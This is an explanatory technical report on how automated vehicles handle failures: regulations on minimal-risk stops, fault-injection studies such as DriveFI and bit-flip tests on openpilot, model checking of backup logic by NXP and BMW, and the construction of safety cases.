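The argument for stopping is also weaker once the car is standing still. A driver at 80 km/h who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 69 m to stop. If a truck hides the robotaxi until the driver is 50 m away, braking alone won't prevent a crash. In a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, a car stopped for two hours forces 2,000 drivers to brake or change lanes.

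Stopping in the lane is reasonable when a car has lost its steering backup or can no longer detect obstacles, but it is a poor response when the car has lost only its server connection. If lost contact with the cloud did cause the Wuhan stops, the cars' design was at fault as well as the connection.

### What the rules require

The current international rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that in November 2026 China, the United States, the European Union and four other countries proposed to start work on amending both. The same month, a UN group was considering nonbinding guidance on what it means to drive in "real time". The draft guidance allows a system to combine sensor readings with information such as maps.

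China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the guide, China's industry ministry says the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN's global regulation and adds further requirements.

In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, 唐 (2026) reports an interview that Sun Hang, who helped draft China's new national standard for automated driving, gave to the state news agency Xinhua. Sun said that a Level 3 car performing a minimal-risk maneuver should aim to stop at the side of the road, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car should aim to reach a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, which Sun called a stricter requirement. Stopping in a traffic lane would meet neither aim, although a car with failed steering may have no alternative.

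According to the ifeng column, the June draft of the standard required that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's onboard system must carry out a reasonable control strategy without relying on remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. The word "reasonable" is open to argument, but combined with the aim of keeping clear of traffic, such a rule would make it hard to defend a car that stops in its lane merely because it has lost its connection.

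Inspectors will review each manufacturer's safety documents and test vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation. They can cut the connection to one test car to see whether it pulls over, but that test can't show what happens when 100 cars try to stop on the same shoulder, so the documents would have to cover that case.

Shanghai's rules, in force since October 30, 2026, also cover what happens after the stop. A driverless test or demonstration vehicle that can't move must make a minimal-risk response, and the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The rules require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with approval. With one officer for every three vehicles, 34 officers would cover 100 cars. If all 100 needed help at once and each took two minutes, the last would wait four minutes for an officer to begin. Sending staff to all of them within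 15 minutes would take up to 100 crews, far more than a company needs when its cars fail one at a time.

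## Testing and proving fault tolerance

The code that handles failures rarely runs in normal driving, so engineers have to look for mistakes in it deliberately, mainly through fault injection and model checking. In fault injection, they cause failures and watch what the car does. In model checking, a computer searches through everything a simplified model of the backup logic can do.

### How fault injection works

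An engineer starts with a fault model, which lists the faults to test, where they occur and how long they last. It might include a flipped bit in the GPU or a camera image that arrives 300 ms late. A tool then inserts a fault while the software drives a car, usually in a simulator, and records whether the car hits something or loses its safety margin. The engineer compares the result with that of the same drive without the fault.

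ROS makes it easy to tamper with messages between two programs. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes tests of racing software in which an extra node receives the messages on a topic and republishes them to the original receivers, unchanged until the tester switches on a fault. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses a similar node to corrupt, drop or delay camera and lidar messages, and imitates a crash with a script that kills a node.

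Testers should try delaying messages both with their original timestamps and with new ones. A monitor that checks capture times will detect an old timestamp. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an attacker sends Autoware old lidar data with new timestamps, which would pass that check. A sensor with a faulty clock could cause the same problem.

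*AVFI* (2019), an early fault-injection tool for self-driving software, counts accidents and traffic violations per kilometer. It also measures the time from a fault to the violation it causes, which is a way to estimate the fault-tolerant time interval for a particular scene.

### DriveFI and the safety potential

Most faults have no visible effect, so a tester can spend weeks on injections and learn little. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) presented DriveFI, a tool that picks out the dangerous faults in advance. They tried it on Baidu's Apollo and ran other injections on both Apollo and NVIDIA's DriveAV.

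DriveFI measures the car's margin as a safety potential:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it travels while braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive both forwards and sideways, with the edge of the lane counted as an obstacle. Suppose a car at 17.9 m/s has an obstacle 60 m ahead and brakes at 3 m/s². It needs 53 m to stop, so $\delta$ is about 7 m. If a fault raised its speed to 19.5 m/s, it would need 63 m, and $\delta$ would be negative.

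For every moment of a safe drive, DriveFI estimates whether the car would have become unsafe if one value in the software had been wrong. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the detected objects and the car's measured motion to the throttle, brake and steering commands, and then to the car's motion at the next time step. Jha and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults.

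1. DriveFI records every variable during a drive without faults.
2. It picks a scene (one camera frame) and a fault, such as the throttle at its maximum. It sets that variable to the wrong value and removes the arrows that lead into it.
3. The network estimates the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
4. DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance. The fault is critical if $\delta$ was positive in the recording and is now zero or negative.
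5. The simulator runs each critical fault to see whether it really causes a hazard.

Step 2 removes the arrows because in normal driving a high throttle usually means that the road is clear. Without that step, the network could infer from a faulty throttle command that nothing was ahead.

### What DriveFI found

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault, most of which set one output to an extreme value. A drive with Apollo had 2,400 scenes, which gives 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. DriveFI picked 561 critical faults from three such drives in under four hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard in the simulator, meaning that the car came within 1 m of an obstacle or left its lane. All the critical faults fell in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

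The reported speed-up of 3,690 times is too high, because it compares a full search of one drive with the selection step alone. A full search of all three drives would take 1,845 days. DriveFI needed about 58 hours including the simulations, which is still roughly 760 times faster. Jha and colleagues did not simulate all the faults that DriveFI rejected, so nobody knows how many dangerous faults it missed.

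Most of the critical scenes occurred when the software had just detected a pedestrian, or when the car was starting to brake or was turning. One of the three drives had no critical scenes because no other vehicle came near the car's path. In one highway example, another driver cuts in and reduces the car's safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 and the car crashes, though the same fault a few seconds earlier might have had no effect.

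By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. Jha and colleagues give three reasons. Driving software recalculates its commands many times a second, so new sensor data soon replace a wrong result. Filters and controllers smooth out sudden jumps. Most scenes also have no obstacles near the car. In one test, the throttle command was wrong for 30 frames in a row, and the software compensated by braking afterwards. When a similar fault came late in another drive, the car had no time to recover.

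The difference in results between chosen and random faults comes partly from the type of fault and partly from DriveFI's choice of scene. If the 5,000 random injections had been drawn evenly from the 295,200 possible faults in the three Apollo drives, about eight should have caused hazards. But many were other kinds of fault, including 2,400 bit flips in the GPU running NVIDIA's software.

### The crashes that DriveFI did not follow up

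Of those 2,400 bit flips, 1.9% silently changed a driving command, and none of these changes endangered the car. Another 7.35%, or about 176, made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues expected the car's backup systems to recover from these failures but did not test this.

A software crash could be as dangerous as a wrong throttle command. In the highway example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s with 2 m to spare, so without a braking command it uses up that margin in about 60 ms. In the earlier watchdog example, the car went up to 400 ms without fresh commands. To find out whether a backup is fast enough, a tester has to crash the main software in DriveFI's critical scenes and let the real backup take over. It is unwise to take fast recovery for granted, since handling a fault took up to 3.2 s in Stoffel's truck tests.

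### Bit flips that last

DriveFI's first explanation for harmless faults doesn't apply to a neural network's weights, which stay in memory from one frame to the next. If a weight is wrong, every new image goes through the same faulty network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, while it drove in a simulator (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*).

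Flipping two randomly chosen bits caused no collisions. Zhao and colleagues then searched the 100 most influential weights for the pair of bits that would most disturb the steering or speed. Those pairs caused collisions in 80.5% of runs when flipped at a random moment, and in 85.5% when flipped at a risky one, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead. The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing in this test, but the test understates the effect of timing because the "random" moments all came between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and fairly close to the vehicle ahead.

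These results show how bad a flip can be, but not how likely it is. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, and flipping random pairs did almost nothing. Common error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits, although it can correct only one. A car could then reload the weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues let the damaged network keep driving.

### Missed vehicles and late perception

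Testers can also inject the effect of a fault without reproducing its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the list of vehicles that perception passes to the controller. A missing vehicle has the same effect on the controller whether a camera, a cable or a neural network caused the error. Their simulated car had to find a gap in a line of five crossing cars at an intersection without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 drives without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

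| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times |
| All positions rotated | 2.5 times |
| Nonexistent vehicle added | 2.2 times |
| Data delayed | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

The figure for delays combines two different results. A 0.58 s delay tripled the odds of a collision, while a 0.29 s delay had no statistically significant effect. At their top speed of 15 m/s, the crossing cars travel 8.7 m in 0.58 s and 4.4 m in 0.29 s.

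This doesn't show that a 0.29 s delay is harmless. In half of the drives meant to have an error, the program decided once, at the start, whether the error would occur. The chance ranged from 1 to 50%, so more than 80% of those drives had no error. A delay in every drive would probably have caused more collisions.

The study also reports that cars came closer to other vehicles when errors were injected, but the errors can't fully explain this. In the drives where the error either lasted throughout or never occurred, the average closest distance fell by 1.73 m. Only about 18% of those drives had an error, so the distance in them would have had to fall by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the 8.6 m average without errors. The two groups of drives must have differed in some other way too. The collision results are more believable because the odds of a collision rose with the chance of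 an error, from no increase at 1% to 8.5 times at 50%.

### Lost frames on real hardware

A simulation on a workstation can hide timing problems that would occur on the car's smaller computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on the car's computer while a second machine simulates the road. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used this method with an NVIDIA Jetson and cameras running at 10 Hz. The table gives the share of drives that succeeded when the computer lost some camera frames, including frames that arrived too late for perception to use.

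| Frames lost | Sharp turn | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

Losing 10% of frames, or about one a second, hardly affects a car following another, but it makes nearly half of the overtaking maneuvers fail. A frame-loss limit based on easy driving would therefore be too loose for overtaking.

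Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in different programs. Faults in perception did the least harm, and faults in control did the most because nothing after control can correct a wrong command. Similarly, the throttle command and the input to the controller together accounted for 42% of the critical faults in DriveFI's results.

*FaultGene* is a language model that writes the test scenarios. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For 1,000 test drives with 20 types of fault, the total time would fall only from 440 to 203 hours, because the drives still take 200 hours. The model is not yet designed to produce scenarios that cause timing failures.

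### Model checking a simple switch

Even 1,000 test drives can miss a failure that occurs only when two events happen in a particular order. Model checking can find such a failure, at least when the model is small enough to search completely.

Suppose a car has a main channel and a backup, each of which sends heartbeats to a switch. The switch's only rule is to hand command to the other channel when it misses a heartbeat from the one in command. At most one channel can fail, but a heartbeat from a healthy channel can get lost. The property to check is that a healthy channel is always in command. The car starts in state A.

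| State | Main | Backup | In command | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy | Healthy | Main | B, C, D |
| B | Failed | Healthy | Backup | E |
| C | Healthy | Failed | Main | F |
| D | Healthy | Healthy | Backup | A, B, C |
| E | Failed | Healthy | Main | B |
| F | Healthy | Failed | Backup | C |

The model checker starts at A and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. It finds that the property is false in E and F, and gives the path to each. On the path to F, the backup fails while the main channel is driving, and then one heartbeat from the main channel is lost. The switch gives control to the failed backup, although the main channel is still working.

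A tester who injected one fault at a time would see only states B, C and D and would conclude that the switch works. One way to fix the rule is to let the switch hand over only if it still receives heartbeats from the other channel. The car can then never reach E or F, and the property holds in every remaining state.

That proof does not account for time, because the switch in the model reacts the instant a channel fails. In a real car with the watchdog described earlier, a failed channel would stay in command for up to 400 ms, so the property as stated would be false. The engineer can instead require a healthy channel to be in command within 400 ms of a failure, but then the model needs a clock.

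Clocks, message queues and extra components all multiply the number of states. Seven components with four states each already have 16,384 combinations.

### A deadlock that needed three messages

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) checks a much larger design, from the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology. The car has a main channel and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors and network, and it responds to faults by changing modes.

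| Mode | When | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | The safety channel has a fault | Drives normally to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | The main channel has a fault or can't handle the conditions | The safety channel pulls over gently |
| Safe stop | The main controller or its network fails | The safety channel pulls over quickly or stops in lane |
| Emergency stop | Another fault follows during a detour or comfort stop | The main controller brakes without using sensors |

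Fu and colleagues described the design in mCRL2, a language for modeling programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. They proved that the design meets five requirements. Two are that the system never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state in which nothing further can happen, and that exactly one working component is always in control. The other three are that the car switches to the right mode when it has to leave normal driving, a detour or a comfort stop. The final model had over a billion states, and the check took several days on a powerful server.

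An earlier version contained a deadlock. The safety channel filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor and then failed. The main controller couldn't send the command for a detour because the network was full, and it couldn't clear the network because it didn't accept messages while waiting to send. Fu and colleagues fixed this by letting the controller receive messages while it waited.

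The design passed every check when the network could hold one or two messages, and the deadlock appeared only when it could hold three. The final proof covers a network that holds three messages, so a real network with a longer queue could still have a deadlock that needs four.

The proof also depends on the strong assumptions that every fault is permanent and always detected, that mode changes are instant and never fail, and that neither the power supply nor the second network fails. The car counts as safe as soon as it begins a safe stop or an emergency stop. Fu and colleagues also allow only combinations of faults that leave at least one mode available. The requirement that a working component is always in control is therefore partly built into the model.

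A proof that assumes faults are detected doesn't cover those that silently change a command. In DriveFI's tests, about a fifth of the GPU faults that had a noticeable effect did this instead of causing a crash or hang, though none of these silent changes was dangerous.

The proof also can't show that the modes are a good idea. During a detour, the car's only remaining response to another fault is an emergency stop without sensors. Deciding whether a driverless car should continue to a repair shop in that condition requires a judgment about risk that model checking can't provide.

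### BMW's backup logic

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) checks a design that BMW was already testing on the road. The design has two channels with separate steering and braking. Seven small programs on different control units jointly select which channel drives. After a failure, they must select a working fallback within 200 ms. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car performs an emergency maneuver such as slowing down.

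The model covers failures of control units, communication links and power supplies. Schmid and colleagues checked 48 single failures and all 2,256 ordered pairs. The order matters because the right fallback can depend on which part failed first. They found one case in which two operating modes were active at once. It occurred only if a communication bus recovered at a particular moment, so random fault injection would have been unlikely to find it.

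They also needed evidence that the checker could be trusted, because a checker that misses errors would pass a faulty design. They therefore applied fault injection to the proof, putting known errors into the model and confirming that the checker found them.

A companion paper, *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020), describes how the team simplified time in the model. The model advances in 10 ms steps, and all control units calculate at the same moment. Real control units run on their own schedules, so one may read another's state just before or just after it changes. The team tried an option that let the units run in any order, but it allowed unrealistically long pauses and produced many false alarms.

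The two papers differ on how much this matters. Schmid and colleagues argue that the variety of failures they consider compensates for it, because the failures can start at any step and last any length of time. Fritzsch and colleagues warn that the check could miss mistakes that depend on the order in which units run. The warning seems justified, since changing when a failure starts doesn't change the order in which the healthy units calculate.

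The search also stops after 70 steps (0.7 s), and the system needs the first 15 steps to start. The 0.7 s is long enough to include a 200 ms handover, but the search rules out only errors that appear within that time. Each failure happens only once per run, so the proof doesn't cover a loose connector that cuts out repeatedly. A 10 ms step in the model matches the real car only if every control unit finishes its work in 10 ms, which requires the timing bounds described earlier.

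### Building a safety case

Fault injection tests real software with its real delays, but only for the faults and scenes that a person or program chose. Model checking covers every sequence of events in a model, which may differ from the real software. Engineers can use each method to check assumptions made in the other. For example, they can replay a path that a model checker found, such as the one with the recovering bus in BMW's design, on real hardware to see whether it can happen. They can also inject faults to measure how many the monitors miss and how long a handover takes.

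A safety case brings such results together in a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the claim that a car survives a crash of its main computer, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The watchdog detects the crash within 300 ms | Crashes and hangs injected on real hardware | The injected faults resemble real ones |
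| The switch never leaves a failed channel in command for longer | Model checking | The software matches the model |
| The backup sends its first command within another 100 ms | A timing bound and measurements | Running times stay within the assumed limits |
| The car then stops without hitting anything | Tests in simulation and on a track | The tests include the dangerous scenes |

A safety case is most likely to be wrong in the assumptions in the last column. If the assumption in one row is false, the results in the other rows can't make up for it. For example, even a perfect switch doesn't help if the watchdog misses the crash. Each assumption therefore needs its own evidence. Yano and Azumi conclude that no combination of current methods can fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system.

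Fault injection can show that a failure is unlikely, but the number of tests limits how low a probability engineers can demonstrate, as it does for measured delays. To show with 95% confidence that a backup fails in fewer than one in a million takeovers, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. A claim that failures are very rare therefore has to rest partly on proofs and independent backups.

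ISO 26262 requires evidence that the backup logic meets its safety goals, and BMW's check became part of that evidence. Independent reviewers confirmed that the check complied with the standard. When the design changes, the team has to revise its formal requirements and run the check again. Fritzsch and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a 40-core computer to check all their failure combinations, which is short enough to repeat for every release. Writing the requirements took much more effort, because someone had to turn each safety goal into a precise formula and then show that the formula could detect a violation.
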